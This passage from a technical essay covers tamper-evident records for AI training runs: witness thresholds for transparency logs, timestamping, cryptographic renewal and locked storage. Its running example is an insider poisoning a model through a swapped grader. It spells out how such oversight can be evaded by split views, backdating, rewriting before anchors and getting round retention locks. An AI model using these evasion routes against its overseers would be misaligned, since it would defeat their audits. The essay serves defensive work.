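A companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, recommends ML-DSA-44 signatures for new witnesses because they resist quantum computers. Each signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older type. Seven witnesses signing all 40 checkpoints would add about 680 kilobytes, which seems acceptable for records that people may dispute many years later.

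### How many countersignatures to require

An honest witness will countersign only one of the two trees, but an insider who can choose among several witnesses can show tree A to some and tree B to others. Syta and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CoSi too. Readers must therefore require enough countersignatures that the two trees can't both get them.

If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* countersignatures on each checkpoint, two conflicting checkpoints need at least 2*k* countersignatures in total. With only *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* of them must have signed both. An honest witness never does that, so a split view needs at least that many dishonest witnesses. Up to *n* − *k* witnesses can be offline without holding up the log.

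| Witnesses (*n*) | Required (*k*) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

Requiring signatures from five of seven witnesses is a reasonable choice for a training log. The log still works and has one history if two witnesses fail, lie or refuse to sign. If readers required only three of seven, an insider could get both trees accepted even if every witness were honest.

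Niels Möller, who works on the Sigsum log, derived a general rule by assuming that the same dishonest witnesses might either refuse to sign or help with a split view. The log can keep running when up to *n* − *k* of them refuse, so it is safe if *n* − *k* is smaller than 2*k* − *n*, which means *k* must be more than two-thirds of *n*. The minimum *k* is 3 for four witnesses, 5 for seven and 7 for ten. With fewer than four, every witness must sign, so a single outage stops the log.

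Requiring signatures from a simple majority of witnesses gives less protection than it seems to. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small hardware witnesses hosted by custodians. When Sigsum's developers considered requiring 8 of the 15 to sign, Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log would need to compromise only one device. Seven honest devices would sign one tree, the other seven would sign a second tree, and the compromised device would sign both, giving each tree the required eight signatures. Möller still thought 8 of 15 was a sensible starting point, reasoning that the easiest attack is through the devices' software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one.

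Dahlberg (2025) replied that 8 of 15 was a rule for users checking a signature, and that monitors should behave differently. Stricter monitors do help. If the training job requires 5 of 7 countersignatures and auditors require 6, a split view between them requires at least 5 + 6 − 7 = 4 dishonest witnesses.

### The same list for every reader

This arithmetic assumes that every reader uses the same list of witnesses. If colleagues trust seven witnesses and auditors trust seven others, the insider can show tree A to the first set and tree B to the second. Nobody would notice the split (Möller, 2022), even though every witness is honest and every checkpoint has seven countersignatures.

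Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, describes the policies now built into Sigsum's tools. Each named policy fixes the accepted logs, the witnesses and the number of countersignatures required. A policy's contents should never change after release, so any update gets a new name. An insider who can edit the witness list on an auditor's machine doesn't need to corrupt any witnesses. A developer could therefore do something similar with its own list, by putting it in the log's first entry and in the audit agreement.

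The training job has to check countersignatures too. If it accepts checkpoints with only the log's signature, the insider can have witnesses countersign tree B for the auditors while the job runs on an unwitnessed tree A. The job needs to wait for witnesses only when someone introduces a new grader or data file, not at all 20,000 steps. A dishonest developer could remove this check, as with the others in the training code.

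### Keeping auditors on an old checkpoint

More subtly, the insider can stop sending auditors anything new. If the auditors' latest checkpoint covers 12,000 entries, they won't see the replacement grader, and all their checks will succeed. Sigsum (2021) points out that this involves no provable misconduct by the log or its witnesses, since the old checkpoint is genuine.

Auditors can use the times in the countersignatures to guard against a stale view, by refusing any checkpoint that five witnesses haven't signed within, say, the past day. If five witnesses have already signed the checkpoint for 12,500 entries, at least three of them would have to sign the old one again before auditors would accept it. An honest witness won't do that, so a stale view requires as many dishonest witnesses as a split view.

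There is still no settled way to get fresh countersignatures to monitors. The C2SP protocol marks that part as unfinished and suggests that monitors might need more countersignatures than other readers, or direct contact with witnesses. In the meantime, a developer and its auditors can agree on their own arrangement, such as having each witness email its latest countersigned checkpoint to the auditors.

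### What a countersignature means

In 2022, Sigsum's designers discussed what a reader can conclude from a single countersignature. Dahlberg (2022) took it to mean that the log is append-only as far as this witness has seen, which rules out a split view only if somebody has shown it to the witness. Möller thought this reading still claimed too much, because the countersignature might be the witness's first, in which case the witness had nothing to compare the tree with. A reader with two countersignatures from the same witness can conclude that the larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one.

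If a developer enrols its log with witnesses after rewriting entry 12,143, the witnesses will follow their procedure correctly and still countersign a false history. The developer should therefore enrol the log before the training run starts, and auditors should keep the countersigned checkpoint from that day.

Möller later reduced a countersignature to three claims by the witness: that it saw this tree, that the tree was the latest it had seen at the stated time, and that the tree includes every entry the witness had countersigned for that log. None of these claims is about what the entries contain, so a witness can countersign a log with a false grader hash or missing steps without doing anything wrong. Witnesses normally never receive the entries. Countersigning is meant to ensure that an auditor who reads a countersigned tree is reading the same entries as everyone else.

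### Who could witness a training log

A private training log can have outside witnesses because they need only its size, root and proofs. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026) describes such a log and concludes that, with a witness, no one has to trust the log's producer about which entries existed and in what order. The log's growth could still reveal when runs happen, as it would on public Rekor, but the developer can hide this by keeping one log for all its runs and adding dummy entries at a steady rate.

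| Witness | Lone insider | Dishonest developer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Enough, if the insider can't reach its key | No protection | It answers to the same executives |
| Rival developer | Strong | Strong, unless both companies gain from a cover-up | It could refuse to sign to cause trouble |
| Outside evaluator | Strong | Useful, but weaker if it depends on the developer for money or access | It may be a small organisation with few staff to run a server |
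| Regulator | Strong | Strong, unless the government itself wants the record changed | It may take years to set up |
| Public witness network | Strong | Strong, if separate organisations run the witnesses | Few witnesses are ready for production use |

Internal witnesses are the easiest to start with. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* describes open-source software for running several witnesses in different regions and clouds, with separate keys. This can stop a log administrator who controls only one of those systems, but a company that owns all of them can make them all sign.

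Rival AI companies are promising witnesses. Syta and colleagues suggested that certificate authorities could witness one another's certificates, and that banks could jointly witness a national digital currency. An AI company has little reason to help a competitor hide a poisoned model, and to do so it would have to countersign two histories during the training run. A rival is more likely to sabotage the log by refusing to sign, but requiring only five of seven witnesses to sign allows for two refusals.

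For the example run, the seven witnesses might be the internal audit team, two rival developers, an evaluator, a regulator and two operators from the public network. A dishonest developer controls the internal audit team and would have to corrupt two more witnesses to produce a split view. If three of its own teams or subsidiaries were on the list, it could do so without outside help. Protection therefore depends on the number of independent organisations on the list rather than the number of servers.

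### The witness network in 2026

In *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda calls the witness network the part of a transparency system that "you can't build alone". A public witness network now exists, but most of it is still for testing. Log operators apply through witness-network.org, which publishes lists of logs that participating witnesses add automatically.

IPng Networks, a network operator, runs one testing witness and one staging witness (a near-final version for trials). The staging witness accepts 100 requests per second, and IPng has tested it at 600 per second with 50,000 logs, so one more log for training records would add negligible load. The company promises best-effort support until December 2029. In late November 2026, its production witness was still being built and had no launch date.

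In April 2026, Google's transparency team, TrustFabric, offered development and staging witnesses, was still preparing a production one, and invited anyone who needed guaranteed service to get in touch. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness runs development software, is fairly likely to hit bugs, and won't page anyone if it fails.

Sigsum's first built-in production policy uses three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three have the same parent company. The 15 ArmoredWitness devices have a similar weakness, since they all come from Google's TrustFabric team. Sigstore planned to build witnessing into Rekor v2, but its public service still uses v1 by default.

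A developer starting a run now would struggle to find seven independent production witnesses on the public network. It could recruit evaluators and rivals directly, since the software is free and the workload is tiny. It could also add public staging witnesses as extras that don't count towards the five.

### Witnesses for AI agent records

In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The system records an agent's model calls, tool calls and other visible actions, seals each run into a signed package, and enters the seals in a Merkle log. Independent witnesses countersign the log's checkpoints, following CoSi. The paper labels the countersigning experimental and doesn't test it in its evaluation.

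NovaFabric's recorder must never stall the agent, so it drops or summarises events when its local storage fills up. The commit-before-use rule instead stops the run if an input hasn't been logged. Across ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call but captured only about 65% of the types of evidence each scenario required, mainly because it doesn't yet support some kinds of event. The log's tree would still be consistent despite the missing events, so witnesses would have no grounds for refusing to sign it.

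Whoever holds the signing key can also seal a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili says no later check would detect it. The paper points to a related design, Notarized Agents, in which the services an agent calls sign receipts for those calls and publish them in a witnessed log. A developer that rents its storage could similarly have the provider act as its second recorder by signing receipts for the files a training job requests, so that the two recorders would no longer answer to the same leadership.

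## Proving when a record was made

A witnessed log fixes the order of its entries but doesn't prove when they were made. Its proofs can show that entry 12,143 comes between entries 12,142 and 12,144, but they would work equally well if someone had written all three last week. The date in an entry is just a field that the recorder copies from its machine's clock.

### Backdating a clean record

Anyone who controls that clock can choose the dates in the log. Suppose the example run takes place in March, with one step every two minutes, and the insider swaps the grader at step 12,000, at 4:10 p.m. on March 17. The company discovers the hidden behaviour in September. If the insider has the recorder's and the log's keys, they could set the clock back to March, write a new log that lists the original grader throughout, with dates two minutes apart, and sign every checkpoint. Only a checkpoint or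 copy that somebody had saved in March could expose the forgery.

A smaller forgery could work even if witnesses had followed the log. In September, the insider writes an approval for the replacement grader, dates it March 16, and claims somebody forgot to log it. The saved checkpoints don't contradict this story, because nobody claims the approval was in the log. Investigators need evidence of when the approval was written.

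Witness countersignatures include a timestamp, but they cover only what is in the log and depend on keys that may not stay secure for as long as the record matters. Rekor v2 doesn't provide signed timestamps. A developer therefore needs a separate way to date its records.

### Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) asked how to date a file that people can edit without leaving a trace. A paper laboratory notebook offers some protection because its numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a new idea into last year's work. For digital files, the method has to date the data itself, regardless of the disk it is stored on.

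The simplest way to prove when a record was made is to have a service keep a copy of every document and note when it arrived. But the service would see its clients' secrets and have to store all their files, and it might lose or misdate some. Haber and Stornetta removed most of these problems by having clients send only a hash. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it, so the client can check the date immediately and the service doesn't have to store anything.

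The service could still lie. An insider with a friend there could get a September hash signed with a March date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta linked each certificate to the one before it. For request number *n*, the service signs:

C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n))

Here *t* is the time, *id* identifies the client, *y* is the client's hash, and *L* is the linking information from the previous request:

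L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

The service also tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask that next client for theirs, check that it contains the disputed hash, and continue along the chain.

The insider's friend can no longer backdate the hash, because other clients already hold the certificates issued after March 17, and none of them contains it. The friend can't postdate a document either, because its certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. The only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of fake clients so long that even the most suspicious investigator would give up before checking all of it.

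Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash determines which users must date and sign it. If a tenth of users were willing to lie and each timestamp needed 20 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ hashes to find one that selected only liars.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, so one root could cover many people's documents. It suggested printing a root in a newspaper every day. Because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, a forger would have to alter all the copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its hash was still appearing in *The New York Times* in 2018.

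### Three ways to get a timestamp today

A developer can now use three main methods to prove when a record was made. In each, it sends only a hash, which can be the hash of a checkpoint covering the whole log.

| Method | What comes back | Precision | Cost | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | A signed token, usually within seconds | About a second | Free from some authorities, paid from others | The authority, including its clock and key |
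| Hash calendar | A chain of hashes, signed at first and later tied to a published code | One second | A commercial service | The operator, until it publishes the next code |
| OpenTimestamps | A receipt in about a second and a full proof in a few hours | Two or three hours | Free | The Bitcoin network |

**A timestamp authority** follows a protocol usually known as RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out:

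1. The developer sends the hash, the name of the hash function, and a nonce (a large random number used only once).
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs everything, and returns it as a token.
3. The developer checks the signature and the hash. It also checks the nonce, which shows that the reply isn't an old one that somebody has replayed.

The authority never sees the checkpoint, and the token doesn't identify the developer. The token can include a margin of error for its time. If two tokens are each accurate to within a second, their times normally have to differ by more than two seconds to show which was issued first.

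The protocol doesn't link one token to the next, so a dishonest authority, or a thief who steals its key, can sign any date. Adams and colleagues warn that such a theft casts doubt on every token signed with the key, though the authority's records may help to identify the genuine ones. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities.

The protocol also lets an organisation run its own timestamping authority. That may be enough against a lone insider who can't access the authority's signing key, but guarding against a dishonest developer requires an outside service whose clock the developer can't control. Such services are easy to find. SK ID Solutions, for example, offers RFC 3161 timestamps as a qualified provider under the European Union's rules for electronic trust services.

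**A hash calendar** is closer to Haber and Stornetta's design. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) describes a system that collects hashes from all its users and builds a new Merkle tree every second. Each tree's root becomes a leaf of a permanent tree, called the calendar. The operator periodically publishes the calendar's root.

The user receives the hashes that connect their document to the calendar. The route through the calendar encodes the time, so the time needs no separate field. In a calendar of eight seconds, numbered 0 to 7, the route from the top to second 5 goes right, left, right, because 5 is 101 in binary. If someone claimed a false time, the route would be different and the hashes wouldn't lead to the published root.

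The company Guardtime runs a calendar of this kind. Its timestamps start with an ordinary digital signature, so they depend at first on Guardtime's keys. Users can later replace the signature with a proof leading to the next published code, after which the date no longer depends on a signing key. A developer should make this replacement before archiving its records. Guardtime prints the codes in periodicals and also shares them electronically. *Blockchain-based publishing layer for the Keyless Signing Infrastructure* (Jämthagen and Hell, 2017) gives once a month as an example of how often an operator might publish.

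**OpenTimestamps** uses the Bitcoin blockchain as the published record. Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer who created it, explains the process:

1. The user's software mixes a random value into the hash and sends the result to a public server.
2. The server combines everything it receives in one second into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server, which is simply a store of timestamps. The user gets a receipt.
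3. The calendar server combines many roots and puts the result in a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A few hours later, the user downloads the remaining hashes, which lead from the original file to the header of a Bitcoin block.

Until the proof is finished, the user depends on a calendar server staying online, so the software uses two by default. A dishonest server can lose a timestamp but can't forge one. Once finished, the proof works without the servers.

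Combining hashes keeps the service free. Todd used the service to timestamp the Internet Archive's 750 million files, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. But the timestamps are imprecise, because Bitcoin's rules allow some error in the time that a block's creator writes in it. Todd thinks that time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly accurate to within a day.

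For the example run, tokens from two outside authorities would give a precise date, and OpenTimestamps would add a less precise one that doesn't depend on either authority's key. Using both methods adds very little work.

### What a date does not prove

A timestamp from March 17 proves that the data existed by then. The data could be much older, and it could be false. Todd mentions ByteCoin, a cryptocurrency whose supporters cited a two-year-old community as evidence that it wasn't a recent scam. Its creators could have spent two years producing valid timestamps for things the public never saw.

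A timestamp doesn't show that a record had only one version. An insider could write two approvals in March, one for each of two graders, timestamp both, and then in September produce whichever was more useful. Timestamping the checkpoints of a witnessed log prevents this, because the witnesses will sign only one history. If a record should have been in the log but exists only as a separate file, investigators should give it little weight, even if its timestamp is valid.

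Timestamps are most useful when investigators know when an attack began. If someone stole an administrator's password on April 2, any record with a reliable timestamp from March must have been made before the theft, so investigators can concentrate on later records.

### Dating step 12,000 from both sides

The developer can show that a record is no older than it claims to be by including something that nobody could have known earlier. More generally, Bayer and colleagues state that a document must have been made after any unpredictable public event it includes and before any public event that depends on it.

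Including a recent, unpredictable value in a log entry shows that the entry was made after the value was published, just as a newspaper in a hostage photo shows that the photo was taken after the paper came out. The value could be the hash of the latest Bitcoin block or the output of a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. Several organisations jointly run one such beacon, drand, so that no single operator can predict its output.

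Suppose the recorder writes the entry for step 12,000 at 4:10 p.m. and includes a beacon value released 30 seconds earlier. The developer then gets a token that is accurate to within a second. The table compares different ways of dating the entry, all on March 17:

| Evidence | Earliest time | Latest time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon value, and a token issued at 4:10:05 | 4:09:30 p.m. | 4:10:06 p.m. | 36 seconds |
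| Beacon value, and the next hourly token at 5:00:00 | 4:09:30 p.m. | 5:00:01 p.m. | About 50 minutes |
| Hash of a Bitcoin block marked 4:02 p.m., and an OpenTimestamps proof in a block marked 7:20 p.m. | 1:02 p.m. | 10:20 p.m. | About 9 hours |

The last row allows for an error of three hours in each block's time.

The insider who writes an approval in September can copy a beacon value from March, because old values stay public. But they can't get a token from March, and a September token can't show that the approval existed any earlier. The token therefore protects against backdating. The beacon value protects against entries prepared in advance, such as 8,000 clean entries that an insider writes before the run and feeds to the log on schedule.

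Even then, the beacon value dates only the final version of the entry. The insider could prepare everything else beforehand and paste in the value at the last moment. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that both limits therefore apply to a document only if timestamping is part of creating it. They gave the example of a telephone switch that can't connect a call without information from the previous one.

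A training run can also use the beacon value to choose the random seed for each step. The seed affects which tasks the model attempts and how it answers them, so nobody could have produced the genuine rollouts before the beacon released its value. The developer also can't pick a convenient seed. An auditor would still have to repeat the step to confirm that the rollouts came from that seed.

### How long an insider has to rewrite the log

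Anchoring means putting a log's root somewhere outside the developer's control. An insider who holds the necessary keys could still rewrite anything logged since the last anchor. With hourly anchors at 4:00 and 5:00 p.m., for example, they could rewrite the entry for the 4:10 swap until just before 5:00, and the next timestamp would then cover the false version. The change would go undetected unless a colleague or witness had saved a checkpoint that covered the original entry.

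Rewriting the log before the next anchor doesn't help the insider much if the change is long-lasting. The replacement grader is still running after 5:00, so the recorder keeps logging it, and the insider has to repeat the rewrite every hour. A brief change is easier to hide. The insider could use the replacement from 4:10 to 4:50, restore the original, and remove all trace of 20 steps and about 82,000 rollouts before the next anchor.

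Shorter intervals reduce the exposure but require more timestamps. The figures below are for the whole run, which lasts almost 28 days, and assume that each token takes up 5 kilobytes:

| Time between anchors | Entries exposed | Rollouts exposed | Tokens | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 720 | 2.9 million | 28 | 140 kilobytes |
| 500 entries (16 hours 40 minutes) | 500 | 2 million | 40 | 200 kilobytes |
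| One hour | 30 | 123,000 | 667 | 3.3 megabytes |
| Ten minutes | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20 megabytes |
| One step (two minutes) | 1 | 4,096 | 20,000 | 100 megabytes |

If an authority charged one cent per token, hourly anchoring would cost less than $7 and anchoring every step would cost $200. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of training a large model. Reliance on an outside service is a stronger reason not to anchor every step, because the developer would need that service 20,000 times. A good compromise is to anchor every hour and also whenever the log receives a new grader, data file or approval, so that the most important entries are exposed to tampering for only a few seconds.

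Anchoring with Bitcoin alone leaves a longer gap. An entry might wait an hour for the next anchor and several more hours for a block, and the block's timestamp could be wrong by another two or three hours. Submitting hashes more often shortens only the first wait.

The insider must also be unable to delete the receipts. OpenTimestamps mixes a random value into each hash, so nobody can find a timestamp on the blockchain without the receipt. If the insider deletes the only receipt for the true version and then timestamps a false version, investigators will see only the false version. The log server should therefore send each receipt to the monitor as soon as the server gets it.

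How much the interval between anchors matters depends on when the person rewriting the record learns what to hide. Haber and Stornetta observed that companies often don't know which of their documents are incriminating until long after writing them. If a developer's leadership first hears of the poisoning in September, daily anchors in March would have been enough. The insider who swapped the grader knew what to hide from the start, so each extra hour between anchors gave them more time to rewrite the record.

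### When a signature scheme or hash function fails

Investigators may need a training record many years after the run, and by then someone may have broken the cryptography that protects it. How much protection remains depends on which part of the cryptography was broken.

Suppose researchers find a way in 2035 to forge signatures made with the log's signature scheme. Anyone who knows the method could then produce a checkpoint with false entries, forge the witnesses' countersignatures, and date them all March 17. If the timestamp authority used the same scheme, its tokens would be just as easy to forge.

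The forger still couldn't change a root that is already in a newspaper, in a Bitcoin block or on an auditor's disk. An investigator can recompute the root from the stored entries and compare it with one of those copies, without checking any signature. This works as long as the hash function remains secure.

The published root also protects the old signatures inside the log. Bayer and colleagues explain that a signature remains good evidence if it can be shown to have existed before anyone could forge one. If the recorder signed the entry for step 12,000 and a root published that evening covers the signature, then breaking the signature scheme in 2035 doesn't cast doubt on it.

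If someone breaks the hash function behind a timestamp, all the earlier timestamps that relied on it come into question, because a forger may be able to make a new file that matches an old hash. Haber and Stornetta contrast this with electronic payments, where payments that have already gone through remain valid even if someone later breaks the method that authenticates them.

### Renewing the evidence

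The remedy is to timestamp the old evidence again with stronger cryptography before the old cryptography fails. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), also known as RFC 4998, standardised two ways of doing this for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more.

A developer uses **timestamp renewal** when a token's signature scheme is weak or the authority's certificate is about to expire. The developer hashes the old token and gets a new token for that hash, without reading the training records again. One new token can cover thousands of old ones.

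**Hash-tree renewal** is for a weak hash function. The developer has to:

1. Choose a stronger hash function.
2. Hash every original file again.
3. Hash all the earlier timestamps for each file.
4. Join the two results for each file and hash them together.
5. Build a new Merkle tree from these hashes and get a timestamp for its root.

Step 2 is essential because the old certificate contains only the old hash of the grader. If an insider can make another grader with that hash, a new timestamp on the certificate alone will fit both files, so the new timestamp has to cover both the grader and the certificate. Haber and Stornetta originally suggested renewing only the certificate, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later.

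For the example run, the 20,000 entries would take seconds to hash. If the rollouts average 20 kilobytes each, they total about 1.6 terabytes, which one machine hashing a gigabyte per second could process in under half an hour. The training data could take far longer. Renewal also can't cover a file the developer no longer has, so if that file turns up after the old hash function fails, it will be hard to authenticate.

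Evidence has to be renewed before the method protecting it is broken, but Gondrom and colleagues warn that a method may have been insecure for some time before the public finds out. They recommend keeping at least two sets of evidence that use different hash functions and come from different authorities with different signature schemes.

### The December 2026 findings

That warning became much more urgent on December 5, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing its unreleased models, each company had found flaws in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the methods they affect. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and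 rely on different mathematics.

The statement names no algorithms, so a developer can't tell whether its checkpoints, witnesses or timestamp authorities use one of the weakened ones. The companies are also withholding their methods and exact discovery dates. Somebody else may have found the same weaknesses earlier, so a signature made before December 5 isn't necessarily safe.

This uncertainty applies only partly to Bitcoin. Its users authorise payments with digital signatures, and it is unclear from the statement whether those signatures are affected. But an OpenTimestamps proof depends on the hashes in a block, so forging a payment signature wouldn't change an old timestamp. A collapse in confidence in Bitcoin could reduce the computing power that protects the blockchain, so auditors have good reason to keep their own copies of the relevant block headers.

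Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. A developer with existing training logs can start immediately:

1. Collect every log's checkpoints, countersignatures and tokens, with the certificates needed to verify them.
2. Hash the collection, anchor it through OpenTimestamps, and get a token from an authority that uses post-quantum signatures, if one is available.
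3. Give copies of the hash to auditors and witnesses.
4. Create post-quantum keys for the log and its recorders, and record the new public keys in the log while the old signatures are still credible.

Signing the old checkpoints again with a new key isn't enough, because the new signature shows only that the developer vouches for them now, and a dishonest developer would also vouch for false ones. Only the anchor shows that a checkpoint already existed when the developer renewed it.

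Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers could fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI-discovered attack had significantly weakened one of them, HAWK, although no production system was affected. It is therefore sensible to sign important checkpoints with two schemes based on different mathematics. One can be a scheme built entirely from hash functions, such as NIST's SLH-DSA, which adds no new mathematical assumption if it uses the same hash function as the log.

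## Keeping the underlying records from being deleted

A witnessed, timestamped log can prove which environment the example run used, but only if somebody still has a copy of that environment. Suppose the insider had also added poisoned tasks to the environment at step 12,000 and deleted every copy once training finished. The log would still hold the new environment's hash, but investigators couldn't use the hash to work out which tasks had changed. The insider could say that the new version fixed a bug and that the files were deleted in a routine clean-up, and nothing in the log would disprove either claim.

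Attackers often destroy evidence. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a report that forensic analysts found signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated. The developer therefore has to protect the files as well as their hashes. In the example run, those files are the data, environments, graders, code, weight snapshots, rollouts and salts.

### From optical discs to object locks

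Engineers often call write-once storage WORM, for "write once, read many". The oldest kinds depend on the medium. A laser makes permanent marks on a recordable optical disc. Write-once tape could physically be recorded over, but the drive identifies the cartridge as write-once and blocks overwriting. Someone can still destroy or lose a disc or tape, so both need a second copy somewhere else.

Cloud providers get the same effect on ordinary disks with software that rejects requests to change a file. US financial regulators accepted this gradually. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) explains that it wrote its 1997 rule on brokers' electronic records with optical discs in mind. It accepted systems that combined hardware and software controls in 2003, and software alone in 2019.

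### Amazon S3 Object Lock

S3 is the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a lock protects one version of a file. If the insider uploads a clean environment under the old name, S3 saves it as a new version and keeps the locked one. An ordinary delete request appears to succeed but only adds a marker that hides the file. A request to permanently delete the locked version fails.

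An investigator who asks for the file by name could still get the clean version, or be told there is no file, so the log entry should include the version's ID.

S3 offers several kinds of protection, and they differ mainly in who can remove them:

| Protection | When it ends | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On the retention date | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
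| Compliance mode | On the retention date | Nobody, not even the account's root user, unless they close the whole account |
| Legal hold | When somebody removes it | Anyone with permission to manage legal holds |
| Event hold | A fixed period after somebody releases it | Depends on whether the file is in governance or compliance mode |

Governance mode is useful for testing, but it is weak protection against an administrator. Deleting a locked file requires an extra instruction in the request, and AWS's web console adds that instruction by default. An administrator with the bypass permission can therefore delete the file through the console as usual.

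In compliance mode, users can extend the retention date but can't bring it forward, so a developer that accidentally locks terabytes of rollouts for 20 years has to keep paying to store them.

A legal hold suits an investigation of unknown length because it lasts until somebody removes it, even if the retention date passes. Removing the hold ends the protection unless a retention date still applies. AWS suggests letting a legal team manage the holds while IT staff manage the storage.

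AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) introduced event holds in September for records whose retention period starts with a later event, such as the end of an audit. The example developer could put each file in compliance mode with a two-year event hold and release the hold when it retires the model. An insider who released the hold early would still have to wait two years to delete the file.

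### Equivalents at other providers

Google has two versions. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* describes a single retention period for a whole bucket, including files already in it. Once an administrator locks that policy, nobody can remove it or shorten the period. Google Cloud's *Object Retention Lock* describes a lock that applies file by file, with modes called Unlocked and Locked that correspond to governance and compliance.

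On Microsoft's Azure, a retention policy starts unlocked so that customers can test it. After they lock it, even account administrators can't delete the files early. Azure also has legal holds. Microsoft keeps an audit log of changes to policies set on a container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket) but not to those set on individual file versions, so container policies are the better choice for training records.

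S3-compatible storage systems don't all offer the same protection. Backblaze's *Enable and Manage Lock Features* describes a compliance mode that applies even to the root user. VAST Data's storage system accepts the same commands but supports only governance mode.

### Getting around a lock

**Locking the file too late** preserves the wrong version. If the insider edits the environment at 4:10 p.m. and a script locks the day's files at midnight, the lock protects the edited file for years. A default retention period on the bucket avoids this by locking each file as it arrives. The data loader should then run its usual hash check on the locked copy. Locking an older file now is evidence only of what it contained on the day it was locked, unless the file matches an earlier log entry.

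**A short retention period** lets the insider wait for the lock to expire and then delete the records. A 90-day lock set on March 17 would expire on June 15, months before the company discovers the hidden behaviour in September. The insider might also upload a file with a one-day lock, because on S3 a file's own setting overrides the bucket's default. Administrators can block this by setting a minimum period in the bucket's policy. AWS also describes a weekly job that finds fixed-date locks close to expiring and extends them.

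In governance mode, an administrator of the whole account can grant themselves the bypass permission. Compliance mode protects existing files, but the administrator can still weaken the rules for new ones. The archive should therefore be in a separate account run by people with no role in training, and the recorder should be able to add files but not change settings.

Requiring two people to approve changes also helps. AWS's approval feature for backups requires a team of at least three people and at least two approvals, but it covers recovering backups, not deleting them. A developer could get a simple form of two-person control over the archive by giving the root user's password to one person and the second login factor to another.

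**Closing the AWS account** eventually deletes even records locked in compliance mode. AWS lets customers reopen a closed account within 90 days. After that, it irreversibly deletes the data, according to the University of Iowa's guidance to its staff. The 90 days should be long enough to catch a lone insider if a monitor tries to read a few archived files every day. The account's activity logs need to be stored outside the account, since AWS deletes log storage in the closed account too.

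Google blocks deletion of any project that contains a locked bucket, but the project's owner can remove the block. Microsoft Azure won't delete a storage account that contains a container with a locked retention policy, but if the customer stops paying, the ordinary terms of the customer's contract determine what happens to the data.

A dishonest developer can delete its records by closing its AWS account and waiting 90 days. The defence is to keep a copy in an account that an outside evaluator or escrow company owns and pays for. The developer can encrypt this copy to keep it confidential.

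**Destroying the encryption key** makes a locked file unreadable. Google stops customers from destroying keys held in its key service while those keys protect locked files, but this doesn't protect files that the developer encrypted before uploading. A safer arrangement is to split the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and give two to the developer and one each to three outside organisations. The developer then can't block access by losing its shares, but the three outsiders could together read the files without its consent.

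Administrators can end a retention period early by changing the clock, mainly on storage that the developer runs itself, since cloud customers can't change the provider's clock. An administrator who sets the machine's clock forward ten years may be able to delete everything immediately. A developer that buys its own hardware should choose a system whose retention clock administrators can't change.

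**A file that never reached the archive** is not protected by the archive's lock. The commit-before-use rule can cover this case too, if the loader rejects a file until the recorder has read the archived copy back and matched its hash to the log. The SEC similarly requires US brokers' systems to check automatically that they have stored each record completely and accurately.

### HardLog's audit device

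A new record stays in the memory of the machine that made it until it reaches safe storage, and an intruder who controls that machine can alter it there. Ahmad and colleagues found that existing audit systems often left records exposed for tens of seconds, because they held records to send in batches, which is faster than sending many small messages. In their tests, a connection carried up to 78 times as much data per second in one-megabyte batches as in 512-byte pieces.

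HardLog shortens the delay with a small dedicated device that plugs into the machine. The device adds new records without overwriting old ones, and only a remote administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete them. If the device fills up, it stops accepting records, and the machine pauses any program that would generate more.

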